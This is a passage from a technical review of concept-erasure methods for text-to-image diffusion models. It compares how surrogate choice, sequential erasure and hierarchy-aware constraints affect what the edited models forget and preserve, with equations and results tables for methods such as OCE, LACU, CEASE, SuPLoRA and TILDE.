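A matrix $P$ with this property is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects all the outputs together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Sun and colleagues motivate this with a small experiment on the word "cat". Halving the weights barely changed the pictures, rotating all the neurons together changed what the model drew, and rotating each neuron separately ruined the picture quality.

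Such an edit can't merge two concepts in the way that UCE does. If it sent the erased concept $e$ exactly to its surrogate $s$ and also left the surrogate unchanged, then $PWe = Ws$ and $PWs = Ws$, and subtracting gives

$$P(We - Ws) = 0.$$

Because $P$ preserves lengths, this is possible only if $We$ and $Ws$ were already identical. For the same reason, neighbouring concepts stay as far apart in that matrix's output as before.

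The objective in OCE also gives the surrogate a smaller role. Let $g$ and $g_s$ be the matrix's outputs for one erased concept and its surrogate, scaled to length one. The erase part then amounts to making $Pg$ point away from

$$u = g - (g \cdot g_s)\,g_s,$$

which is the part of the erased concept that the surrogate doesn't share. If the two have nothing in common, $g \cdot g_s = 0$ and $u = g$, so the surrogate drops out of the calculation. "Car" and "cat" would give the same edit for a celebrity if both were perpendicular to the celebrity's name. A related surrogate does make a difference. With $g = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (0.8, 0.6)$, $u$ is $(0.36, -0.48)$, which has a length of 0.6 instead of 1, so the push is weaker and spares what the two concepts share.

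Sun and colleagues tested the choice of surrogate by erasing five everyday categories one at a time, with surrogates such as "truck" for "automobile" and "horse" for "deer". In a second test, they erased 100 celebrities at once.

| Test | Surrogate | Erased concepts recognised | Kept concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Empty prompt | 7.4% | 97.9% |
| Objects | Random | 6.2% | 98.3% |
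| Objects | Chosen | 4.6% | 98.7% |
| Celebrities | Empty prompt | 4.3% | 91.6% |
| Celebrities | "Car" | 4.5% | 94.7% |
| Celebrities | "Cat" | 4.2% | 92.2% |
| Celebrities | "Person" | 3.9% | 94.5% |
| Celebrities | "Celebrity" | 3.4% | 94.4% |

The chosen surrogates erased better in both tests, but only by one to three points, and for birds the empty prompt erased slightly better. The object test is a weak measure of harm to neighbours, because it has only ten categories and several other methods, including UCE and SPEED, also kept about 98%. The celebrity test is more informative, since the kept concepts are all people and the empty prompt lowered preservation by about three points.

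Neither test measures whether the replacement is useful. "Car" did about as well as "person" in the celebrity test because the face detector only checks whether it recognises the celebrity. But a user who asks for an official portrait would care whether the picture shows a person or a car. Sun and colleagues concede that OCE's outputs may fall between concepts instead of matching the surrogate, which makes the method less suitable for replacing one specific thing with another.

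Constraining the edit doesn't by itself make the choice of surrogate unimportant. SPEED also constrains its edits, yet changing its surrogate moved recognition of erased objects by 45 points. Its constraint protects the kept concepts, but its erase term still measures the distance to the surrogate. OCE differs in both its constraint and its erase term, and the formula for $u$ suggests that the erase term is an important part of why the surrogate matters less in OCE. Sun and colleagues built a version of OCE that keeps the rotation but tries to match each surrogate exactly. With 100 celebrities, it left 7.6% of the erased ones recognisable and kept 91.4% of the others, worse than the full method on both measures. Varying the surrogate in that version would show whether the constraint or the erase term matters more.

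*TEA* (2026) also doesn't use the surrogate as a target. It trains a small classifier to separate the text encoder's outputs for unwanted prompts from those for safe prompts, then trains the encoder to move the unwanted ones across the boundary. The safe prompts only mark which side is acceptable. In one test, the researchers made the safe prompts by deleting the unwanted word without replacing it, so "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach", and erasure still worked. But deletion doesn't always leave a clearly safe prompt. For example, "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity.

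### Building a nearby surrogate

The best surrogate may not correspond to any word. *CoreUnlearn* constructs one by changing only part of the model's response to the erased concept. It starts with the difference that the concept's name makes to the noise prediction,

$$\Delta = \epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing),$$

and trains a small network to split $\Delta$ into four parts. They differ in whether they change when the starting noise changes and whether they change when the text vector changes slightly. To train the network, the researchers compute $\Delta$ for the original prompt and for a slightly altered version, swap the parts that the alteration should not affect, and require the network to reconstruct both versions correctly.

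The part that depends on the text but stays the same across pictures should carry the concept's identity. The edit pushes this part away from its original value, holds the other three fixed, and stops once the part has moved by 3% of the length of $\Delta$. The aim is to move the response just far enough from the original that a classifier no longer recognises the concept.

In tests that erased one of ten objects at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.4% of pictures and the other objects in 87.8%, compared with 90.5% for both in the original model. With Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, which uses the empty prompt as its surrogate, the classifier also recognised the erased object in 9.4% of pictures, but the others in only 82.1%. With Concept Ablation, which uses a broader category, the figures were 7.2% and 82.9%. The comparison did not include a method that uses sibling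 surrogates, which would be the stronger competitor.

The edit made only a small change inside the model, but it changed pictures of the erased object about as much as UCE and Concept Ablation did. The FID between pictures from before and after the edit was 260, compared with 259 for each of the other two methods. The method's objective also only moves outputs away from the original concept, so it doesn't ensure a useful replacement. *CoreUnlearn* describes the result as a "shallower" erasure and acknowledges that adversarial prompts could recover the concept.

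For faces, distance is easier to define. Arc2Face is a diffusion model that generates a person's face from an identity vector, a list of 512 numbers produced by a face-recognition network. In *PIU*, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues erase one person from Arc2Face by using another person as the surrogate. They argue against an empty surrogate because the model still associates a generic face with it, and moving towards that face could change other attributes or reduce picture quality.

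Their training target has the same form as ESD's, with the surrogate's prediction in place of the empty prompt's:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(c_s) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_s)\bigr).$$

With $\eta = 0$, this is plain replacement, and larger values also push away from the erased person. In a test on ten people, plain replacement reduced the similarity between the generated faces and the erased person from about 0.76 to 0.56, but the faces still had recognisable traits. Similarity fell to 0.34 with $\eta = 1$ and to 0.19 with $\eta = 3$, but the faces looked worse with $\eta = 3$.

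The researchers expected a moderately similar surrogate to work best, and tested five levels of similarity between the surrogate and the erased person. The combined score measures both how well the model forgets the erased person and how well it preserves the others.

| Similarity of surrogate to erased person | Remaining similarity to erased person | Similarity of other people to themselves | Combined score |
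|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.712 | 65.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.392 | 0.713 | 46.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.463 | 0.716 | 23.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.449 | 0.714 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.713 | 42.7 |

Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose 0.2 because other people's faces stayed closest to the originals in overall quality. But the most distant surrogate in the table erased the person best, and the third column hardly changes. At 0.4 and above, the "other" person may be the same person under a second label. When the objective has a strong preserve term, a closer surrogate seems to do little to preserve other people's identities.

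Without the preserve term, the model's images of other people also began to look like the surrogate. Their similarity to the people they were meant to show fell to 0.23, and their similarity to the surrogate rose to 0.40, compared with 0.02 when the preserve term had its usual weight.

### What a specific replacement costs

A nearby surrogate does less damage partly because it changes the model less, but this can leave more of the erased concept behind. Bui and colleagues tested this by prompting the edited models with synonyms, such as "trash truck" after erasing "garbage truck". With synonyms, the erased object was absent from the classifier's top five guesses in 62% of AGE's pictures, compared with 96% when the prompt used the original name. The figure for synonyms was 85% for MACE and 99% for UCE. The order reversed for synonyms of kept objects, which the classifier recognised in 90%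 of AGE's pictures, 73% of MACE's and 44% of UCE's. A developer who only wants the model to stop responding to a trademarked name might accept AGE's result, but one who must prevent pictures of the object would not. A better surrogate also cannot remove the limit set by overlap, if the assumptions behind that limit hold.

A specific surrogate can also add unrequested content. SELECT replaces sexual content with "a gardener planting flowers in a public park", which could put flowers in an image of an office. With SPEED, this surrogate left far fewer nude pictures than "a person wearing clothes", but FID on ordinary captions rose from 25.8 to 31.6. With MACE, FID rose from 9.2 to 14.3. Choosing a surrogate for each prompt, as some methods for repeated erasure do, could preserve the rest of the scene.

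The harm is most serious when the surrogate is a real person. PIU creates its surrogate vector by averaging vectors from one person's photographs in a public collection of celebrity portraits. Someone who asks the edited model for the erased person gets a face resembling this other person, who never agreed to the substitution. If the request is for something defamatory or sexual, the edit moves the harm from one person to another. The edit still passes tests that measure only the erased person's likeness.

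A generic surrogate avoids the problem, with little apparent loss of performance in text-to-image models. "A person" gave a slightly better balance than SELECT's choices under MACE, and "person" and "celebrity" were among the best surrogates tested in OCE. Heng and Soh's "a middle aged man" gave usable faces in place of Brad Pitt's. Arc2Face accepts only identity vectors, so a developer would have to construct a fictional face and check that it doesn't resemble a real person's.

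## Loss of capacity when many concepts are erased

A developer who receives removal requests over several months can erase the concepts simultaneously or sequentially. In simultaneous erasure, the developer returns to the original weights for each new request and erases every concept requested so far in one edit. In sequential erasure, they edit the current model to erase only the newly requested concept, so each edit builds on the last. Sequential erasure takes less computation but damages the model much more.

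Erasing overlapping concepts one at a time can disturb earlier edits. Suppose a developer starts with the identity matrix and wants to send two overlapping concepts, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), to the surrogate (0, 0, 1). One joint edit can send both exactly there. But if the developer makes the smallest edit for the first concept and then the smallest edit for the second, the first concept ends up at (0, −0.48, 1.24), which is neither the original concept nor the surrogate, because the second edit isn't constrained to preserve the result of the first.

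Researchers have proposed two explanations for why whole models collapse under sequential erasure. One, which underlies the method Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning (LACU), is that fixed surrogates require overly large changes and that nothing protects neighbouring concepts. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* instead attributes the collapse to the accumulated movement of the weights.

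### Choosing a surrogate for each prompt

George, Murata and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of LACU in *Distill, Forget, Repeat*. For each request, they freeze a copy of the current model as a "teacher" and train a "student" that starts from the same weights. The student learns to respond to a prompt containing the erased concept the way the teacher responds to a replacement prompt. At first, a language model wrote the replacements. For example, it turned "A dog playing with its puppies" into "A cat playing with its kittens".

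In the revised method, the language model only proposes candidates. The choice depends on the score-prediction distance, which measures how differently the image model denoises the same pictures under two prompts. For prompts $p$ and $p'$, it is in essence

$$d(p, p') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\epsilon_\theta(z_k, t_k, p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, t_k, p')\|_2^2,$$

an average over $K$ noisy latents $z_k$ at steps $t_k$. Because the student starts as a copy of the teacher, this is also roughly the erase loss at the start of training. The nearest candidate therefore requires the smallest change in the model's predictions.

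Apples are one of the concepts that George and colleagues erase. They write 100 prompts for each concept and get ten candidate replacements for each prompt. Suppose one prompt is "a red apple on a desk", and three of its candidates have these invented distances:

| Candidate | Distance from the apple prompt |
|---|---|
| "A red pomegranate on a desk" | 0.03 |
| "A red ball on a desk" | 0.07 |
| "A notebook on a desk" | 0.12 |

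LACU would choose the pomegranate. For "an apple hanging from a branch", it might choose a pear. Mapping both prompts to "an object" would change the predictions more and discard the desk and the branch.

Selecting by distance alone would favour a synonym of the erased concept. George and colleagues avoid this by telling the language model to leave that concept out of every candidate. As with Adaptive Guided Erasure, the result depends on the quality of the candidate list.

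A later erasure request can also target the fixed surrogate itself. If a developer had used "apple" as the surrogate for all fruit, a request to erase apples would map apples to apples and change nothing. LACU recalculates the distances for each request and finds a new surrogate. But prompts that earlier edits redirected to apples could still produce them.

LACU uses the same distance to decide which neighbours to protect. A language model lists related concepts, and the method selects the ten whose names are closest to the erased concept's name. In a technique called replay, the teacher generates pictures of these neighbours and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for them. Random prompts about other subjects protect the model more broadly, and a penalty limits how far the weights move from their values before the request. Because the teacher is the previous model, not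 the original, the student can inherit capacity lost in earlier requests.

### Ten requests in a row

George and colleagues erased ten characters, celebrities, objects and styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one after another. They averaged the results over five random orders and used a vision-language model to judge the images. The original model's accuracy was 89%. "Related" prompts concern concepts similar to the erased ones, and "general" prompts concern unrelated things.

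| Method | Related, after 1 | Related, after 5 | General, after 5 | Erased, after 10 | Related, after 10 | General, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 69% | 6% | 3% | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| UCE | 65% | 30% | 26% | 96% | 8% | 5% |
| ESD-x | 55% | 29% | 28% | 96% | 9% | 8% |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 49% | 36% | 55% | 99% | 15% | 23% |
| Concept Ablation | 73% | 58% | 64% | 90% | 34% | 34% |
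| Gradient projection | 68% | 69% | 78% | 83% | 61% | 71% |
| DUGE | 70% | 73% | 80% | 74% | 62% | 73% |
| LACU | 84% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 72% | 87% |

*Distill, Forget, Repeat* describes existing methods as collapsing after three to five requests. This is true of MACE and three methods not shown here, which all scored 10% or less on both related and general prompts after five requests. Concept Ablation declined more slowly, and DUGE and gradient projection, both designed for repeated requests, did not collapse. The UCE results are suspect because UCE's accuracy on general prompts was only 39% after one request, far lower than other studies suggest.

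MACE's 97% erasure score means little because the model can draw almost nothing. After ten erasure requests, its CLIP score on prompts for erased concepts was 19.4, compared with 29.1 for LACU, so its pictures probably left out the rest of the prompt as well.

DUGE preserved other concepts fairly well, but its erasure score fell from 96% after one request to 74% after ten. It may have erased later concepts less thoroughly, or earlier ones may have come back. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes between these possibilities for individual training images by testing each image just after its removal and again after the last request.

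Adaptive Guided Erasure chooses its surrogates carefully but still collapsed. George and colleagues conclude that a better surrogate is not enough if nearby concepts remain unprotected. They also tested four ways of choosing surrogates within LACU:

| Basis for the choice | Related, after 1 | Erased, after 10 | Related, after 10 | General, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed surrogate | 88% | 86% | 41% | 55% |
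| Language model's choice | 86% | 95% | 60% | 76% |
| CLIP similarity | 81% | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| Score-prediction distance | 84% | 92% | 74% | 87% |

The fixed surrogate did the least harm to related concepts after one request but the most after ten, so a test with a single edit would have missed its main disadvantage. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the surrogate, because the method of choosing neighbours for replay also varied.

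Another test kept the score-prediction distance but removed other parts of the method. After ten requests, accuracy on related prompts was 39% with the weight penalty but no replay, 61% with replay but no penalty, and 74% with both. Well-chosen surrogates without replay thus did about as badly on related prompts as fixed surrogates with replay.

The language model matters less than these two components. When George and colleagues replaced it with prompt templates and a list of concepts from the same category, LACU erased 85% and kept 81% of related concepts and 87% of general ones. Styles remained harder to erase cleanly than objects and people because the features of styles are more widely shared.

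### Movement of the weights

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares sequential and simultaneous erasure. The researchers started with a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 styles and 20 objects with over 98% accuracy. They erased 12 styles or 12 objects and tested the model on 12 other styles and 8 other objects. They used Concept Ablation and EraseDiff, and ran a further check with Sculpting Memory, a method for erasing several concepts.

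Both main methods worked well for the first request. Under sequential erasure, the models continued to suppress the erased concepts but soon lost the ability to draw others, and after 12 requests they no longer produced meaningful pictures. Simultaneous erasure preserved far more of this ability, but the total amount of training grew faster than the number of requests because the developer had to erase all the earlier concepts again with each new request.

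After one request, sequential and simultaneous erasure had moved the weights a similar distance, measured as $\|\theta_n - \theta\|_2$, where $\theta_n$ are the weights after $n$ requests and $\theta$ the original ones. As the number of concepts increased, this distance grew rapidly under sequential erasure but stayed nearly constant under simultaneous erasure. Erasing each concept separately from the original weights also moved them a similarly small distance.

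Sequential erasure initially used a fixed number of updates per request, while simultaneous erasure stopped once it had removed 99% of the concepts. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the same stopping rule for both. By the sixth concept, each approach had used 2,100 updates in total, but sequential erasure had still moved the weights much further, so the number of updates alone can't explain the difference.

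To connect movement with damage, the researchers approximate the change in the training loss $L$ on kept concepts:

$$|L(\theta_n) - L(\theta)| \le \|\nabla L(\theta)\|\,\|\theta_n - \theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\theta_n - \theta\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so moving further from the original weights allows more damage but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers also found that the loss curves very little near the original weights and more further away, so the collapse may happen at distances where the approximation is no longer accurate.

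They then tested additions to existing methods that limit the change to the weights:

| Addition | How it works |
|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | Penalises movement since the previous request; L1 favours changing few weights, and L2 avoids large changes to any one |
| Selective fine-tuning | Trains only the weights most important for erasing the new concept |
| Model merging | Erases each concept separately from the original weights, keeps the largest changes from each edit and averages them |
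| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each update that would affect related concepts |

All of them improved preservation. Merging did best overall among the first three, which don't consider meaning. These three protected unrelated concepts better than related ones, so a model with styles erased generated objects better than it generated other styles.

Gradient projection addresses that weakness. A language model suggests concepts related to the erased one, and their text vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. The method replaces each gradient $g$ for the cross-attention matrices with

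$$g' = \bigl(I - C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}\bigr)\,g,$$

which has no component along the related concepts' vectors. It preserved related concepts best for both styles and objects. When the researchers erased objects, it protected unrelated concepts slightly less well than merging or selective fine-tuning did, and combining it with these additions gave further gains. ESD also collapsed when the researchers erased celebrities one after another from the larger SDXL model. There, merging alone beat gradient projection alone, and the two together did better still.

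### How far the explanations agree

The two explanations are largely compatible. A distant surrogate requires a larger edit, and the total movement of the weights is the sum of all the edits. Twelve edits of equal size move the weights 12 times as far as one edit if they all point in the same direction, but only about 3.5 times as far if they are perpendicular to each other. The effect of a given movement on neighbouring concepts depends on whether the edits protect them. *Distill, Forget, Repeat* itself lists weight movement as a cause of collapse, and LACU penalises this movement.

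Neither explanation seems sufficient by itself. Concept Ablation uses fixed surrogates in both approaches but preserves much more when it erases concepts simultaneously, so fixed surrogates alone don't cause the collapse. LACU with fixed surrogates lost most of its accuracy on related concepts despite a penalty on weight movement, but that penalty might have allowed more movement with fixed surrogates than with nearby ones.

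To test the explanations separately, researchers could vary the surrogate while stopping every run at the same total weight movement and the same level of erasure. If distant surrogates still did more damage, weight movement alone could not explain the difference. Researchers could also use LACU to erase the concepts all at once and one at a time, with the same surrogates and replay prompts. Any remaining difference would come from making the edits in sequence.

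*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* comes closest to such a test. It proposes a method called CEASE, which adds two constraints to SPEED. Each edit to a value matrix has the form $\Delta_i = a_i b_i^{T}$, where $b_i$ determines which prompts trigger the change and $a_i$ determines the direction in which it pushes the output. After $N$ edits, the squared change for a prompt with vector $c$ is

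$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i c\Bigr\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(b_i^{T}c)\,(a_i^{T}a_j)\,(b_j^{T}c).$$

With 100 edits, 9,900 of the 10,000 terms involve two different edits. These terms disappear if the edits are in perpendicular directions, so one constraint keeps each new edit away from the main directions of earlier ones. The other constraint requires $b_i^{T}c_s = 0$, where $c_s$ is the surrogate's vector. Without it, 100 edits that all use "person" as the surrogate can keep changing the model's response to "person" and to any prompt that resembles it.

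The researchers erased 100 celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model's kept celebrities were recognisable in 70.6% of pictures.

| Constraints added to SPEED | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| Avoid earlier directions | 1.5% | 63.7% | 59.7 |
| Protect the surrogate | 3.5% | 65.2% | 48.6 |
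| Both | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

Protecting the surrogate helped more than the other constraint, and adding that constraint brought only a small further gain. All the edits used the same fixed surrogate, so a generic surrogate can remain usable after 100 erasure requests if the edits don't change the model's response to it. This qualifies LACU's argument against fixed surrogates, although erasure became slightly weaker.

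In the same test, UCE and gradient projection produced black images or noise for erased, kept and unrelated prompts. "Person" is an informative surrogate, but each new edit uses the current model's response to it as the target, and earlier edits may already have damaged that response. An informative surrogate can therefore lead to degenerate outputs after enough erasure requests. The outcome also depends on the model, as UCE did not collapse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, though 47% of pictures of erased celebrities remained recognisable.

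The size of the change does not reliably predict the damage. UCE changed the value matrices' outputs for ordinary captions slightly less than CEASE did, yet its images were far worse. This measurement excludes the key matrices, which UCE also edits.

### Damage to the broader category

Erasing many concepts at once avoids the build-up of successive edits, but it can still damage the category they belong to. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing "person" as more celebrities are erased. They argue that suppressing many individuals also suppresses the features they share.

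This can happen even without the loss of distinctions that occurs when several concepts share a surrogate. In a single matrix, if an edit $\Delta$ changes the outputs for the erased vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_k$, it changes the output for their average by the average of those changes:

$$\Delta\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\Bigr) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta e_i.$$

When many concepts are averaged, their individual differences tend to cancel, leaving what they have in common. The average of 30 celebrities may be close to "person". If the edit pushes most of the celebrities in a similar direction, it will push "person" that way too.

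Tu and colleagues group the erased concepts by similarity, then ask a language model to name each group's broader category, which they call a supertype. Jays, macaws and bald eagles, for example, come under "bird". Their method protects "bird", whereas Concept Ablation would use it as a surrogate.

Each group then gets one small addition to the cross-attention matrices, trained to reduce attention to the erased concepts as in MACE. A separate loss term keeps the rest of each picture intact. With the addition, a text vector $h$ produces

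$$W'h = Wh + ABh.$$

In their method, SuPLoRA, Tu and colleagues choose $B$ so that $Bh = 0$ for any vector $h$ in the space spanned by descriptions of the category. They freeze $B$ and train only $A$, so the output for those vectors remains $Wh$ whatever $A$ learns. Finally, they merge all the additions into one set of weights by least squares, so the protection is no longer exact.

The test of the method erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. A CLIP score multiplied by 100 measured the quality of the broader categories.

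| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Kept objects recognised | CLIP score for categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.3 |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 24.8 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 25.5 |
| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 26.0 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 26.1 |

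SuPLoRA preserved the most while erasing about as well as MACE and UCE. Forget-Me-Not scored 22.3 in the last column even though it often produced unusable noise, so the useful part of that scale is only about four points wide, and small differences on it matter.

Most of the benefit for categories came from freezing $B$, whatever its values. In a separate comparison, an ordinary trainable addition scored 25.2, one with a frozen random $B$ scored 26.1, and the full method scored 26.2. This makes sense because $B$ has only five rows, while the text vectors have 768 dimensions. Five random directions contain, on average, less than 1% of a vector's squared length, so they barely overlap with "person" or "bird". The full method helped more with kept celebrities, who were recognised in 83.4% of pictures, compared with 81.1% for the frozen random $B$.

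Grouping mainly saved storage, reducing the additions from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes with little effect on quality. Several groups, such as "dog", which held only the Dalmatian, contained just one concept and so had nothing to share. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the erased concepts have little in common. Dividing celebrities further by gender, occupation and skin colour raised the category score only from 26.1 to 26.5.

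Damage also spreads across categories as the number of erased concepts increases. The table shows how often a classifier recognised kept objects.

| Concepts erased | MACE | SuPLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 10 objects and 10 celebrities | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| 20 objects | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| 20 objects and 20 celebrities | 59.1% | 73.9% |

Under MACE, adding ten celebrities to the list of concepts to erase harmed objects almost as much as adding ten more objects did. SuPLoRA reduced this spillover but did not prevent it. Its constraint protects only the erased concepts' own category, so nothing specifically keeps the update trained on celebrities from affecting objects.

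## Erasing without naming a surrogate

A developer can choose a poor surrogate, and has to choose again for every new concept. George and colleagues avoid this choice in *TILDE*. For each prompt, their target for the edited model is the distribution of pictures closest to the original model's that contains little of the erased concept.

Three other methods depart from the usual mapping, though not all of them avoid using a surrogate. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) trains on whole denoising sequences instead of single steps. *TEA* uses safe prompts to mark a boundary, and Choi and colleagues use unbalanced optimal transport to edit generators that produce an image in one pass.

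| Method | What the developer supplies | What decides the result for the erased concept |
|---|---|---|
| TILDE | Short descriptions of the erased concept | What the original model draws for the same prompt when it doesn't draw the concept |
| EraseFlow | A safe prompt | What the original model draws for the safe prompt |
| TEA | A collection of safe prompts | The text vectors of the safe prompts, taken as a group |
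| Unbalanced optimal transport | Example pictures of the concept | Which realistic pictures are close to the original one |

### The closest distribution without the concept

Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the original model's distribution of pictures for prompt $c$. The energy $E(x)$ is a score that is high when picture $x$ clearly shows the erased concept and zero when it doesn't. George and colleagues look for the distribution $q$ that solves

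$$\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c)\bigr)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim q}\,[E(x)] \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the most evidence of the concept that the developer will tolerate on average.

For a single prompt, the solution takes a few lines. Add the limit to the divergence with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$, and use a second multiplier $\mu$ to make the probabilities sum to one:

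$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \beta\Bigl(\sum_x q(x)E(x) - \delta\Bigr) + \mu\Bigl(\sum_x q(x) - 1\Bigr).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ is zero, so $\ln\bigl(q(x)/p(x)\bigr) + 1 + \beta E(x) + \mu = 0$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(c)},$$

where $Z(c)$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each picture keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how strongly it shows the concept. If the original model already meets the limit, $\beta$ is zero and nothing changes.

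Suppose a prompt yields the erased concept in 60% of pictures, one harmless kind of picture in 30%, and another in 10%. Let the factor be 0.01 for the concept and 1 for everything else.

| Kind of picture | Original | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept | 60% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| First harmless kind | 30% | 30% | 73.9% |
| Second harmless kind | 10% | 10% | 24.6% |

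The harmless kinds keep their ratio of 3 to 1. A model that drew the concept 1.5% of the time and the first harmless kind the rest of the time would meet the same limit, but its divergence from the original would be 1.12 nats instead of 0.83. Training that only rewards the absence of the concept gives both models the same reward.

### When harmless pictures are rare

The example works because 40% of the original pictures were already harmless. A prompt that names the concept directly may leave far fewer. If 99.9% of the pictures show the concept, the same factor gives

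$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001} \approx 0.91,$$

so the concept still appears in 91% of pictures. Both cases can occur in one edited model, because the limit applies to the average over all prompts and $\beta$ is the same for each of them. Guidance probably makes the hard case more common, since it makes pictures follow the prompt more closely.

To bring the concept down to 1% for this prompt, the factor would have to be about 0.00001. The other 99% of pictures would then be of kinds the original model drew once in a thousand attempts. For "English springer", these might be other spaniels, but might also be empty lawns or malformed animals. If half of these are malformed, about half of the edited model's pictures will be too. The formula can't improve on them, because it gives every harmless picture the same factor and can't introduce a picture the original model never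 draws.

TILDE's target has no term for usefulness, so its replacements are only as good as the images the original model produces when it fails to draw the requested concept. This weakness differs from that of an uninformative surrogate, because TILDE's target doesn't favour blank squares and will rarely contain them if the original model rarely draws them.

George and colleagues treat a model retrained without the concept as the ideal, but their derivation does not guarantee that the reweighted distribution matches the one such a model would sample from.

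### CLIP as the detector

To compute the energy, George and colleagues use CLIP. For Pikachu, they write four short descriptions, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and average the picture's similarity to them. With $s(x)$ for this average, the energy is

$$E(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau, \\ k\,\bigl(e^{a(s(x) - \tau)} - 1\bigr) & \text{if } s(x) > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0.22 for characters, 0.21 for objects and 0.20 for styles. The slope $a$ is 10. The scale $k$, which absorbs $\beta$, is the smallest of four values between 0.5 and 5 that erases the concept reliably.

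With $k = 5$ and the threshold for characters, a picture with a similarity of 0.30 keeps 0.2% of its original weight, while one with 0.23 keeps 59%. With $k = 1$, the first picture would keep 29%. The target therefore suppresses some pictures of Pikachu more than others. Those with the lowest CLIP similarity, perhaps because the character is small, half hidden or badly drawn, are the most likely to remain.

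The threshold protects pictures that have little to do with the concept. When George and colleagues removed it, Pikachu disappeared from every picture, but accuracy on both related and general prompts collapsed. They recommend setting the threshold so that 90% to 95% of harmless pictures fall below it. The remaining 5% to 10% still receive a penalty, and pictures of neighbouring concepts are the most likely to be among them. They acknowledge that ambiguous concepts, or concepts made up of several elements, may need a better detector than CLIP.

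### Training towards the target

The formula describes finished pictures, but a diffusion model makes its choices one denoising step at a time. George and colleagues use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a technique for training a model to produce results in proportion to given weights. They assign each noisy latent $z_t$ a weight $F_t(z_t)$, which is in effect the average of $e^{-E}$ over the pictures that the original model could still reach from there. The edited model should then satisfy

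$$\frac{p_{\theta'}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c)}{p_{\theta}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c)} = \frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1})}{F_t(z_t)}.$$

In the 60% example, the weight at the start is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.406. Suppose the first step leads to one of two latents. The original model reaches the first latent 37.5% of the time, and 10% of the finished pictures from it show the concept, so its weight is 0.901. For the second latent, 90% show the concept, so its weight is 0.109. The edited model should multiply the chance of the first latent by 0.901/0.406, which raises it to 83%. Multiplying these factors over a whole sequence cancels the intermediate weights and leaves $e^{-E}$ for the finished picture, divided by a constant.

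Nobody can compute these weights exactly, so training uses their gradients. At a noisy latent, the model estimates the finished image in one step, and the gradient of that image's energy gives the direction that reduces evidence of the concept. A small extra network learns to correct the estimate. Training then adjusts a LoRA adapter on the attention layers until the difference between the edited and original models matches the corrected gradient. If the evidence of the concept in the estimated image is below the threshold, the energy contributes nothing and the edited model should behave almost like the original.

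George and colleagues don't claim that training reaches the target. Even a loss of zero would determine only the gradients, not all of each step's probability. Their proof also assumes that the starting noise doesn't affect the weight, which is only approximately true. Training takes three to five hours per concept on one high-end GPU.

### Results for TILDE

George and colleagues tested TILDE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked the pictures with a vision-language model. In the table, "erased" is the share of pictures for the erased concept that don't show it, and "related" is accuracy on neighbouring concepts. DUO trains the model to prefer pictures without the concept.

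| Method | Objects: erased | Objects: related | Characters: erased | Characters: related | Styles: erased | Styles: related | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 99% | 64% | 88% | 76% | 130 |
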